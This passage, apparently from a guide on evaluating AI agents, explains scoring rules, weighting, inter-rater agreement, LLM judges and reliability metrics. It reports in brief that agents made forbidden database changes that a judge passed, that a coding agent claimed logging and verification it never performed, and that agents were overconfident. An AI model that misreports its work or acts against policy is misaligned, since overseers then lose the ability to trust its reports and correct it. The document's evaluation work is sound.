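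- **Weighted average**: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ. Each dimension adds to the total in proportion to its weight.
- **Geometric mean**: s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ. Low scores pull the result down further than in an average, and a zero on any dimension makes the whole result zero.
- **Lowest dimension**: min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). The result is the agent's worst score, and weights play no part.
- **Pass marks**: the agent passes only if each score reaches the minimum set for that dimension.

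Scoring is compensatory if strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. The weighted average is fully compensatory, the geometric mean is partly compensatory, and the last two rules are not compensatory.

### Two agents under four rules

Pallikala and Hariprasad use a weighted average in EEFA. Preserving human control and avoiding harm each count for 25% of the result, honesty for 20%, and privacy and accountability for 15% each. An agent that scored 3 out of 10 on preserving human control and 9 on the other four dimensions would get 7.5 overall, which is higher than the 7 for an agent that scored 7 on all five.

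| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 7.0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 6.8 | 7.0 | B |
| Lowest dimension | 3 | 7 | B |
| Pass mark of 5 on every dimension | Fails | Passes | B |

A's average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.5, and its geometric mean is 3^0.25 × 9^0.75, or about 6.8. B wins on the geometric mean, but small changes would reverse that result. If all five dimensions had equal weight, A would score 7.2 and win. A would also win under EEFA's weights if its score for human control rose from 3 to 4. The geometric mean penalises a serious weakness, but an agent with one can still win.

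A geometric mean gives a supplier more reason to fix a weakness than an arithmetic mean does. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to country rankings by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. One extra point on a low score raises the first country's geometric mean by 19%, but one extra point on any indicator raises the second country's by only 4%.

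### When failure cannot be made good

If the refund agent sends money to a stranger and the bank can't recover it, good privacy practices don't make up for the loss. A pass mark suits this kind of dimension best, because the organisation can choose which weaknesses should disqualify an agent. The lowest-dimension rule also stops high scores from offsetting low ones, but it applies to every dimension, so poor screen-reader support would count as much as a missing stop button.

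A pass mark for a whole dimension may still be too loose. Under EEFA, an agent that nobody can interrupt can score 7.5 for human control, so it could meet a pass mark of 7. Agent B could have a similar fault despite its score of 7, so the retailer should set the pass mark on the stopping criterion itself.

Some evaluators combine an average with a limit. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a tool called AgentPex checks agents' traces and calculates a weighted average that can't exceed the lowest score on any critical check. If human control were critical, agent A would get 3. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 and gives an agent 0 for safety if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, whatever its other safety results. This limit doesn't apply to an agent at 19%, so near misses are worth a close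 look under such a rule. Princeton researchers who test agents' reliability keep safety out of their average.

Not every method called "non-compensatory" gives this protection. The OECD describes one that compares countries in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each does better. Applied to the two agents, it would put A ahead by 75% to 25%, because it doesn't count how far A falls short on human control.

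### What weights do

People usually choose weights to show how important each dimension is, but the OECD points out that weights in an average work as rates of exchange. EEFA gives human control a weight of 25% and privacy 15%, so 5 extra points on privacy make up for 3 lost on human control. A retailer that wouldn't accept this exchange shouldn't use those weights in an average, even if it agrees that human control matters more than privacy.

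Weights that differ only slightly also have little effect. The *AI Agent Evaluation Tool* publishes no formula, but its six weights range from 1.0 to 1.3 and add up to 6.8. If each weight is divided by that sum, each dimension would count for between 14.7% and 19.1% of the total, compared with 16.7% under equal weights. Error recovery, with a weight of 1.1, would count for 16.2%.

An agent that scored 3 on autonomy and control and 9 on everything else would get 7.94 with these weights and 8.00 without them. The largest possible difference is 0.44 points out of 10, which would require full marks on the three most heavily weighted dimensions and zeros on the other three.

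Evaluators can set weights in several ways, including using statistical methods and asking experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD considers all weights, even equal ones, to be value judgements. It says the points method works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators, and warns that experts may assign points by urgency instead of importance. For example, if the refund agent had paid customers twice last week, a panel might put most of its points on error recovery.

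Overlapping criteria can give a behaviour more weight than intended. If two criteria reward the agent for asking a clerk about doubtful refunds, that behaviour counts twice. A high correlation between scores on two criteria is a reason to check for overlap, but the criteria may still measure different things.

### Why averages assume equal steps

EEFA's ratings of 0, 1 and 2 form an ordinal scale, which puts the levels in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. An average counts the step from 0 to 1 the same as the step from 1 to 2, even when one makes a bigger difference. On the refund agent's stopping criterion, the first step could mean that a stop command works at all, and the second that it prevents one last payment.

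Suppose a rubric numbers its three levels 0, 1 and 2. An agent that scores 2 on one criterion and 0 on another has the same total as an agent that scores 1 on both. Numbering the levels 0, 1 and 3 would put the first agent ahead by 3 to 2, while numbering them 0, 2 and 3 would put the second ahead by 4 to 3. The raters' judgements are the same in each case, and an ordinal scale only ranks the levels, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of numbers.

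Pass marks avoid this problem because they only need the levels to be in the right order. The lowest-dimension rule also assumes that a 3 on privacy is as bad as a 3 on human control.

A short scale also makes small leads unreliable. Human control has four criteria in EEFA, so its score moves in steps of 1.25. Raters could give agent A 2.5 or 3.75, but not 3. A change of one level on one criterion moves the overall score by about 0.3. If raters marked A one level lower on two of these criteria, its lead of 0.5 over B would disappear.

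### Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

A buyer comparing two agents can work out the weight at which their ranking changes. If w is the weight on human control, A's average is 9 − 6w and B's is 7, so they tie when w is one third. A buyer who gives human control less than a third of the total weight should prefer A under this rule, and one who gives it more should prefer B. The buyer can therefore choose between them without settling on an exact weight.

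With more agents and dimensions, the evaluator can set a plausible range for each weight, recalculate the ranking for many combinations of weights, and record how often each agent comes first. The OECD recommends varying other choices at the same time, including the combination rule and which indicators to leave out. It suggests drawing the combinations at random and reporting how many places countries move on average from the original ranking. Changing the combination rule alone can greatly alter a ranking. In the handbook's example index of technology in 23 countries, South Korea came fifth by the average and sixteenth by the geometric mean, with equal weights both times.

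Published tests of agents show how much the results can vary:

- In *DSAEval* (2026), researchers ranked 13 data science agents under 66 combinations of weights for reasoning, code and final results. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 came first in 60 of them. MiMo-V2-Pro came first in the six that put the most weight on code.
- In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build computer games from written designs, 34 of 36 pairs of agents kept their order as long as each of the three parts of the score had at least half its usual weight.
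- In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which scores research agents on two tiers of criteria, Claude led under every weighting that used both tiers. GLM led when the researchers kept only the tier of consensus criteria.
- In *Dual Exam* (2026), GPT 6 Astra stayed first when the researchers weighted the four task areas equally instead of weighting every task equally, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth to second. A company that had ruled out the leader on price would get different advice from the two rankings.

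Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents only if each is better at something. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, therefore check whether one agent scores at least as well as another on every property and better on at least one. If so, no set of weights can rank that agent lower. Rankings in the capability tests may be fairly stable because strong agents tend to do well on every part. This pattern may not hold for a rubric that combines human control with privacy and usability.

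### The CASE index

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a rule between the average and the lowest score. They rate how well a company governs its agents on four layers: individual agents, groups of interacting agents, human supervision, and the operation of the whole fleet. Assessors score each layer from 0 to 1, usually in steps of 0.25, based on the safeguards the company can document. The index is

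M = 0.6 × m_min + 0.4 × m_mean

where m_min is the lowest layer score and m_mean is the plain average of all four. Because the lowest layer also counts towards the average, it carries 70% of the weight in total, and the other three carry 10% each. An index below 0.25 puts the company at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00.

In the worked example, a company scores 0.75 for individual agents, 0.25 for groups, 0.50 for supervision and 0.75 for operations. The lowest score is 0.25 and the average is 0.5625, so the index is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.375, or level 1. The company gains most by improving groups, its weakest layer. Raising that score to 0.50 would bring the index to 0.55, or level 2. Raising individual agents to 1.00 would increase the average by the same amount but bring the index only to 0.40, still level 1.

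Telukunta and colleagues rejected the geometric mean as their main index because it would give every company a score of zero if they all lacked the same layer. Their results still show nearly as little variation. They scored 35 company deployments using public case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements, and treated anything undocumented as absent. All 35 fell in the lowest band, with indices between 0 and 0.125. None scored above 0 for governing groups of agents, and 28 had the same scores, 0 on that layer and 0.25 on each of the other three.

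Every deployment's lowest score was 0, so the index was 0.4 times the average and ranked the deployments in the same order as the average would. The 28 identical deployments averaged about 0.19, so they would also be below level 1 on the average alone. The formula therefore isn't the main reason for their results.

The treatment of missing evidence matters more. Companies don't publish all their safeguards, and Telukunta and colleagues describe the scores as lower bounds. They also accept that few companies yet run large groups of agents. A retailer with one refund agent has no interactions between agents to monitor, so a zero on the groups layer might only mean that the layer doesn't apply. Raza and colleagues mark a dimension "not applicable" when they have no suitable test for that type of system. If assessors left out the groups layer for the 28 identical deployments, each would have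 an index of 0.25 and move up to level 1.

A buyer can't use the published scores to choose between those 28 deployments, but the result could still be useful as a warning. Telukunta and colleagues say that 30 of the 35 would reach level 1 with a register of how their agents interact and one measure of the agents' collective behaviour. A buyer whose supplier runs several agents together could ask for both, and the answers might reveal differences between suppliers that the published scores don't show. But the study didn't compare the scores with later failures in the same deployments, so it doesn't show that moving up a level would make failures less likely.

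### One number or a profile

A single number makes it easier to compare agents and track changes between versions. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel rated suppliers from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions and added the averages with equal weights, giving totals between 9 and 90. Without these totals, a purchasing committee comparing six suppliers would have 54 scores to consider. Its members would probably combine them in their heads using weights that nobody had written down, whereas a published formula can be challenged. The researchers consider equal weights suitable for an overview of the market, but say that buyers should choose weights for their own workload.

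A total can hide a serious failing, as Agent A's total of 7.5 hides its score of 3 for human control. Raza and colleagues therefore report a profile, which shows each of eight dimensions separately, and set no default weights. If a decision needs a total, evaluators must declare and justify the weights before scoring. Otherwise a team that already knows the scores could choose weights that make its favourite win. Raising the weight on human control from 30% to 35%, for example, would put B ahead of A. Qi and colleagues also compare agents property by property, and calculate a weighted total only for a deployment whose priorities are known.

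A profile is less informative when its dimensions get similar scores. If raters who like an agent score it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect, all nine scores may reflect one general impression. Very similar scores across unrelated dimensions are a warning sign of this effect.

A buyer can use both formats. The retailer could first reject any agent that fails a criterion where the resulting harm would be irreversible. It could then rank the rest using weights chosen in advance, and keep the full profiles for the people who will supervise the agent. If it required a score of at least 5 for human control, it would reject agent A before calculating its average.

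## Whether different raters reach the same score

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent raters give the same agent the same score. Two raters using the same rubric and traces might give the refund agent 7 and 4 out of 10 for human control. If the pass mark is 5, the retailer's decision then depends on who did the rating. Most of the rubrics described so far come with no evidence about inter-rater agreement.

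### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of criteria on which two raters give the same mark. This share can be high even when the raters rarely agree on which criteria the agent failed. In this invented example, two raters mark an agent pass or fail on each of 40 criteria.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 30 | 4 |
| Rater A fails | 4 | 2 |

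They agree on 32 of the 40 criteria, or 80%. But each of them passes 34 of the 40, so they would agree often even if they handed out passes at random at that rate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both raters would pass the same criterion by chance 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and fail it 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), so pₑ is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

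Kappa depends heavily on how common passes are. If each rater had passed half the criteria, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. The low figure still points to a problem, because the raters agreed on only 2 of the 10 criteria that at least one of them failed. A retailer deciding whether to deploy the agent most needs to know about its failures.

Pallikala and Hariprasad set a target kappa of 0.70 for EEFA. With the pass rates above, the two raters would have to agree on about 37 of the 40 criteria to reach it. Pallikala and Hariprasad have not yet run the trial, in which two trained raters would apply the rubric to six published benchmarks, using papers, documentation and code. Reaching the target would show that raters can agree when they score tests of agents, but not that they can agree when they score an agent's traces.

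Small trials also give imprecise results. *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, by the usability research firm MeasuringU, gives an example with a kappa of 0.73, just above EEFA's target, and a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.99.

### How evaluators disagree about interfaces

Evaluators have long disagreed when applying the usability heuristics that agent rubrics borrow. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, ran four experiments in which people inspected an interface for problems. Individual evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the problems, while the combined lists of three to five evaluators included many more.

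Those figures show what share of the problems each person found, but two people who each find 40% may find different ones. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John measured the overlap in *The evaluator effect in usability studies* by having four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Together the evaluators detected 93 problems. All four detected 20% of these, and 46% were each detected by only one evaluator. Because they all watched the same recordings, differences between test users can't explain the result.

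Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of three usability methods, including heuristic evaluation. They found that evaluators differed in the problems they reported, whether the evaluators were novices or experienced and whether the problems were severe or cosmetic. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. For each pair of evaluators, Hertzum and Jacobsen divided the number of problems both had found by the number at least one had found, then averaged the results over all pairs. They didn't use kappa, which suits a fixed list of items better than an open search for problems. By Hertzum and Jacobsen's measure, the two raters in the table agree on 20% of the failures.

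A rubric with 40 fixed criteria should reduce this effect, because both raters have to answer every question. But they still have to find the evidence, and one may notice a double payment in a long trace that the other misses. The heuristics that matter most for control may also be the hardest to use. Nielsen found that evaluators had more difficulty applying the heuristics on exits and user errors than the others, and recommended extra measures to find these problems.

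Evaluators may not notice that they disagree. Hertzum, Jacobsen and Molich (2002) had 11 usability specialists each inspect a website alone and then combine their findings in four groups. On average, the problems reported by any two specialists overlapped by 9%, yet the specialists thought they largely agreed. They interpreted their different observations as signs of the same underlying issues, and the meetings made them more confident in their own inspections.

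Amershi and colleagues tested Microsoft's 18 guidelines by asking 49 design practitioners to apply them to 20 popular products that use AI. They wanted to find out whether the guidelines were relevant and clear across many products, and the results supported their relevance. The guidelines are therefore a reasonable source of criteria, but the results don't show how often two practitioners would reach the same verdict on the same product.

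### People scoring the same AI system

The recent study closest to the refund agent is *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026). Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 simulated conversations in which agents handled airline and retail requests. For each, they recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed company policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

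| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was the task handled correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Was the decision to change data right? | 75% | 0.48 |
| Did the agent follow policy? | 74% | 0.31 |

The policy figures come from a second round of rating. In the first round, the two raters agreed on only 65% of the conversations, so they met and settled on a narrower criterion, under which an agent complied if the final state did, regardless of any missteps it had corrected along the way. Raw agreement rose, but both raters also marked more conversations as compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Both had the full policy document throughout. A criterion such as "follows the returns policy" may therefore be much less reliable than it looks.

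Legal experts agree somewhat more when the task is narrow. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training then scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters and ordered scores. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

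Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Other disagreements were about particular cases. For example, the three scores for one credit-scoring system's risk management were 1, 5 and 5.

Alpha can also fall below zero when raters often agree. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to rate 37 requirements that a tool had written for two real systems. For correctness, 91% of expert pairs agreed on whether a score should be high or low, but alpha was −0.13. Almost every score was 4 or 5, and some experts habitually gave 5 where others gave 4. The experts agreed that the requirements were good but disagreed about which were better, so a buyer could use such ratings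 to reject bad work but not to produce a ranking.

The same five experts also classified the two systems under the Act. All five said that a tool for ranking job applicants was high-risk. Three said the same of a tool that segments medical images and predicts body statistics, but one considered it prohibited and one couldn't tell. The researchers chose this second system because its classification was contestable, so experts may disagree less often about ordinary systems. Still, a rubric author who includes only the criteria for high-risk systems has to decide whether a system is high-risk before anyone starts scoring it.

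Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) suggest how such splits arise in *Self-Service or Not?*. They studied 78 employees of a large company, through observation or logs, who used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems. The employees brought their own systems, so the study doesn't measure agreement between raters. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Participants in the observed sessions struggled with terms such as "safety component", and several answered the question about prohibited practices by imagining how someone could misuse the system, not by considering its intended purpose.

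Sorting the Act's provisions is easier. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Their overall agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, met the study's threshold of 0.61 for substantial agreement. Kappas for individual pairs and categories ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most about requirements for documents and least about those that call for judgement on whether a risk is specific to AI.

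### Language models as raters

Reading traces takes people a long time, so many evaluators give the work to a language model, called a judge. The judge typically receives the task, the trace, a criterion and its anchors, and returns a score with a reason. The evaluator then compares a sample of these scores with scores from people.

Agreement can be very high when each question is narrow. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge and human raters gave the same answer on 96% of 941 decisions about agents' work, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other almost as often as either disagreed with the human raters. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) splits each task into subgoals, gives the judge grading notes for them, and reports kappas from 0.84 to 0.92. But it counts ambiguous cases as agreeing with the judge, which somewhat inflates those figures.

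*iOSWorld* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone. Its judge agreed with people on 86% of criteria, but kappa was only 0.69, partly because the agents met two thirds of the criteria, which made chance agreement high. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 between a judge and the average score of three experts, close to the 0.87 among the experts. Agreement was slightly lower on whether the agent had verified its results, since people differ on how much checking is enough.

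Im's judge, which gave one pass or fail verdict on each whole conversation, did far worse. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the human labels for task correctness in only an estimated 58% of conversations, and nearly all its errors were passes that should have been fails. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had changed the database when policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer wasn't entitled to cancel, and the judge passed all 11. The conversations had often ended politely, and giving the judge the policy document didn't change these verdicts.

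A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 when it judged without the policy. With the policy it failed all 11, but also 40 of the 55 conversations that the human raters considered correct in every respect. Marino and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical. It became less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less well on the other measures. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a stricter prompt will fix a lenient judge.

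A judge's biases may be stable, in which case repeating the test won't reveal them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges comparing two written answers. Two of the models had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away. All 21 models showed very little preference for longer answers, a bias that earlier studies had found to be large.

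A rubric that scores one trace at a time avoids the problem of order, but scoring traces brings other biases. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes three: preferring a longer trace when the extra steps add nothing, missing a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and missing wrong values in a tool call. For the refund agent, the last could mean overlooking that it paid $400 instead of $40. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge and three psychologists scored 1,080 rubric items from 0 to 2 and agreed exactly on 91.8% of them. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1, so it tended to give full marks for partial success.

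Some dimensions may be too vague for judges to score. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three models rated simulated agents finding their way around New York while other agents tried to mislead them. The judges agreed fairly well on how directly an agent headed for its goal, but poorly on how easily other agents manipulated it (alpha = 0.204). *CONSCIENTIA* treats those scores as a guide to broad trends and doesn't base strong claims on them.

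### Keeping checks apart from judgements

Some criteria don't need a judge, because a program can compare the agent's claims with the trace. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) builds an evaluation method around the distinction between these criteria and those that do need a judge. Before testing starts, experts write difficult scenarios, scoring guidelines and audit rules. A tool then runs the agent through the scenarios, checks the trace against the audit rules, and has a language model score the agent from several perspectives, such as safety or privacy. The reports show the results of the checks separately from these scores.

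The checks found failures that someone reading the agents' messages would probably miss. On 8 of 50 turns, one coding agent claimed to have logged, updated or verified something when the trace showed no such action. A financial agent that was required to log each substantive discussion had 40 such discussions but made 10 log entries.

The scores were less stable. The median score was 7.76 out of 10 when the judge was the smallest of five models and 6.27 when it was the largest. On task success alone, the medians were 8.27 and 5.00. Bousetouane, whose company makes the tool, attributes the difference to larger models being stricter. The study didn't include every combination of agent and judge, so some of the gap may come from differences between the agents each model scored. Nobody has yet compared the scores with those of human experts, so it is also unclear which model was most accurate.

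Some checks that look mechanical also require judgement. Counting log entries is mechanical, but someone has to decide which of the agent's turns were substantive discussions. If two raters disagreed about that, they would get different failure rates from the same trace. An audit rule for the refund agent would be more reliable if it required a log entry after every payment call, because a program can count those.

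NIST is developing a related tool that checks whether an agent's factual claims are supported. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes a probe as a language model that compares a claim with a trusted document under a strict rubric. The first probes check whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent has left out part of the source's message, and whether the evidence is strong enough for the agent's conclusion. Each verdict comes with a reason and goes into an audit trail.

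A person can therefore look up the passage and challenge the verdict, which is harder with only a score of 7. But the probes still rely on language models' judgements, especially about whether evidence is strong enough, and NIST gives no figures for how closely they agree with people. A probe of this kind could check the refund agent's reading of the returns policy, but it wouldn't establish whether the bank had sent the money.

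### Raising agreement, and the cost

Writing criteria about things raters can observe is probably the most effective way to get them to agree. They are less likely to disagree about whether "the agent starts no payment after the stop command" than about whether "the agent respects human control". The more specific criterion takes more work to test, because whoever builds the test needs a copy of the payment system and access to its records.

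Detailed definitions help too, as long as raters apply them as written. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three language models labelled conversations using the same long definitions. The people disagreed about the non-violent crime label in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models disagreed in 84. One reason was that people filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without considering whether it also fitted the category they were labelling. Raters scoring agents could do the same when criteria for override and escalation overlap. The models agreed more often but weren't necessarily more accurate, since they may share the same misreading.

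Requiring evidence makes disagreements easier to resolve. EEFA calls for a short note with each rating, and if the note identifies the step in the trace behind the rating, a second rater can look at the same step. Before scores count, a practice session can reveal raters' habits, such as the harshness or leniency of some experts in AIReg-Bench. The experts in ClawTrack practised on five examples, which the results exclude.

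A second rater and a procedure for settling disagreements take the most time and money. Im's two raters disagreed on at least one question in 62 of 120 conversations and discussed each of these. If reading a conversation took 15 minutes and each discussion took 10, one rater would need 30 hours to read the whole set. Two raters would need 60 hours between them, plus about 20 for the discussions. For formal compliance assessments, Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system, not including a second opinion.

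A retailer could limit the expense by using two raters only for the criteria that can disqualify an agent. It should calculate agreement from the scores given before any discussion, because scores that raters have settled together always match. Automating the rest makes sense only with enough use. Bousetouane gives the number of test runs at which the Human-on-the-Bridge method becomes cheaper than having people review every run:

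N* = C_c / (C_h − C_e − rC_r)

where C_c is the cost of preparing the scenarios and rules, C_h the cost of a human review, C_e the cost of an automated run, r the share of runs that still need a person, and C_r the cost of each of those reviews. If preparation cost $6,000, reviews cost $30, automated runs cost $2 and one run in ten needed a person, the method would break even at 240 runs. The formula leaves out the cost of errors that the automated judge misses.

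High agreement doesn't show that a score is right. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* notes that its raters' shared professional background may have led them to the same interpretation. A judge can also agree with people without being able to tell good work from bad. In the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, the judge sided with the majority of experts on the correctness of all 37 requirements, but a judge that gave every requirement a high score would have done the same.

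Criteria chosen for the sake of agreement may also leave out what matters. Im's narrower policy criterion ignores missteps that the agent later corrects, but a customer who was first refused a refund and then granted it may already have complained. Im also tested a simple program that checks whether a database change took place against whether the task called for one. It always gives the same answer for the same conversation, and it caught all 11 of the forbidden changes that the judge passed. But it caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the human raters found the decision to change data wrong. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

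## Controlled tests of agents: consistency, calibration and error recovery

A trace records one attempt at one task. To find out whether the agent would do the same tomorrow, or after a payment call fails, a tester has to repeat the task and change one condition at a time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and scored the results with twelve metrics, grouped under four dimensions that recur in the safety engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

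| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes and faults? | Success when tools fail, when data formats change, when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination between successes and failures, Brier score |
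| Safety | How often and how badly does it break rules? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of the violations |

Predictability overlaps with what many rubrics call trust, and the metric for tool failures overlaps with error recovery. None of the twelve metrics measures whether a person can stop the agent, so they can't support a score for control.

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customers who ask an airline's agent to change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

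Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with the setting that controls random variation at zero where the provider allowed it. Other runs used five rewordings of each request, some with typos and abbreviations, or changed date formats and data field names. In another set, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the traces for broken rules.

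Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The project's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Consistency and repeated success

For one task, the score for outcome consistency is

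(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. If it succeeds 90% of the time on a task, the formula gives (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. A success rate of 10% also gives 0.64, because the agent fails just as reliably as the other one succeeds. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

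The score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. Suppose two refund agents both succeed 90% of the time. One fails every gift-card refund and completes all the others. It scores 1 on every task because its results never vary, and the retailer can send gift-card refunds to a clerk. The other fails one attempt in ten on every kind of refund, so it scores 0.64 and the retailer doesn't know which refunds to check.

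Five runs per task also make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over many sets of five runs. The agent with a 90% success rate would average about 0.71. The preprint's formula had a larger flaw. It gave a task 0 unless all five runs had the same outcome, so the preprint's consistency scores aren't comparable with the current ones.

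A retailer may care more about long runs of success. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the agent gets eight in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9^8). It would need a 98.7% success rate to get eight in a row right 90% of the time. Testers call the chance of succeeding in all k runs pass^k. The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, which is practically certain for this agent over eight runs.

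Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low across the models, and current frontier models weren't reliably better. The agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. On GAIA, the cost of the same task also varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

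How much unpredictable failure matters depends on the agent's level of autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a clerk who reviews each refund, but could be unacceptable if it issues refunds without review.

### Rewording the request

A robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. Changing data formats caused few problems for most models, but the effect of rewording requests varied more. Scores for rewording on the Princeton University dashboard range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that normally solves 70% of tasks and scores 0.80 would solve 56% when users phrase their requests differently.

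The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading may still lead to the right booking change. In an open web search, the same misreading can send the agent to different sources, and later steps build on the mistake. Tests that use only one polished version of each request could therefore overstate how well an agent will handle ordinary customers, especially on open-ended tasks.

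### Whether the agent knows when it is wrong

Calibration and discrimination are different parts of this ability. The testers measure calibration by grouping tasks by the agent's stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its actual success rate, and subtracting the average gap from 1. They measure discrimination by pairing successful tasks with failed ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the successful task. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

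An agent that reports the same confidence for every refund can be perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use those scores to tell which refunds are wrong. The clerk needs discrimination, which even a badly calibrated agent could provide if it gave its lowest scores to the refunds it got wrong.

On the dashboard, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 and discrimination from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, with 80.0% success, scores 0.80 on calibration but only 0.54 on discrimination. A retailer could use this agent's confidence to estimate fairly well how often it fails, but the confidence would be almost no help in choosing which refunds to check.

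The models' calibration also differed by task. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, every agent was severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models were modestly better. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the highest-confidence answers improved accuracy no more than keeping a random selection. This is a problem for rubrics that give credit for displaying a confidence score, because many companies would use such a score in customer service.

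Faulty tests can distort these figures. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. Removing the flawed τ-bench tasks improved predictability scores for nearly all the agents.

The team uses the Brier score as its overall figure for predictability. It is

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The twelve metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, but this one isn't entirely. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and about 0.95 if it is 95%. The more accurate agent gets a higher score for predictability without being any better at spotting its own errors.

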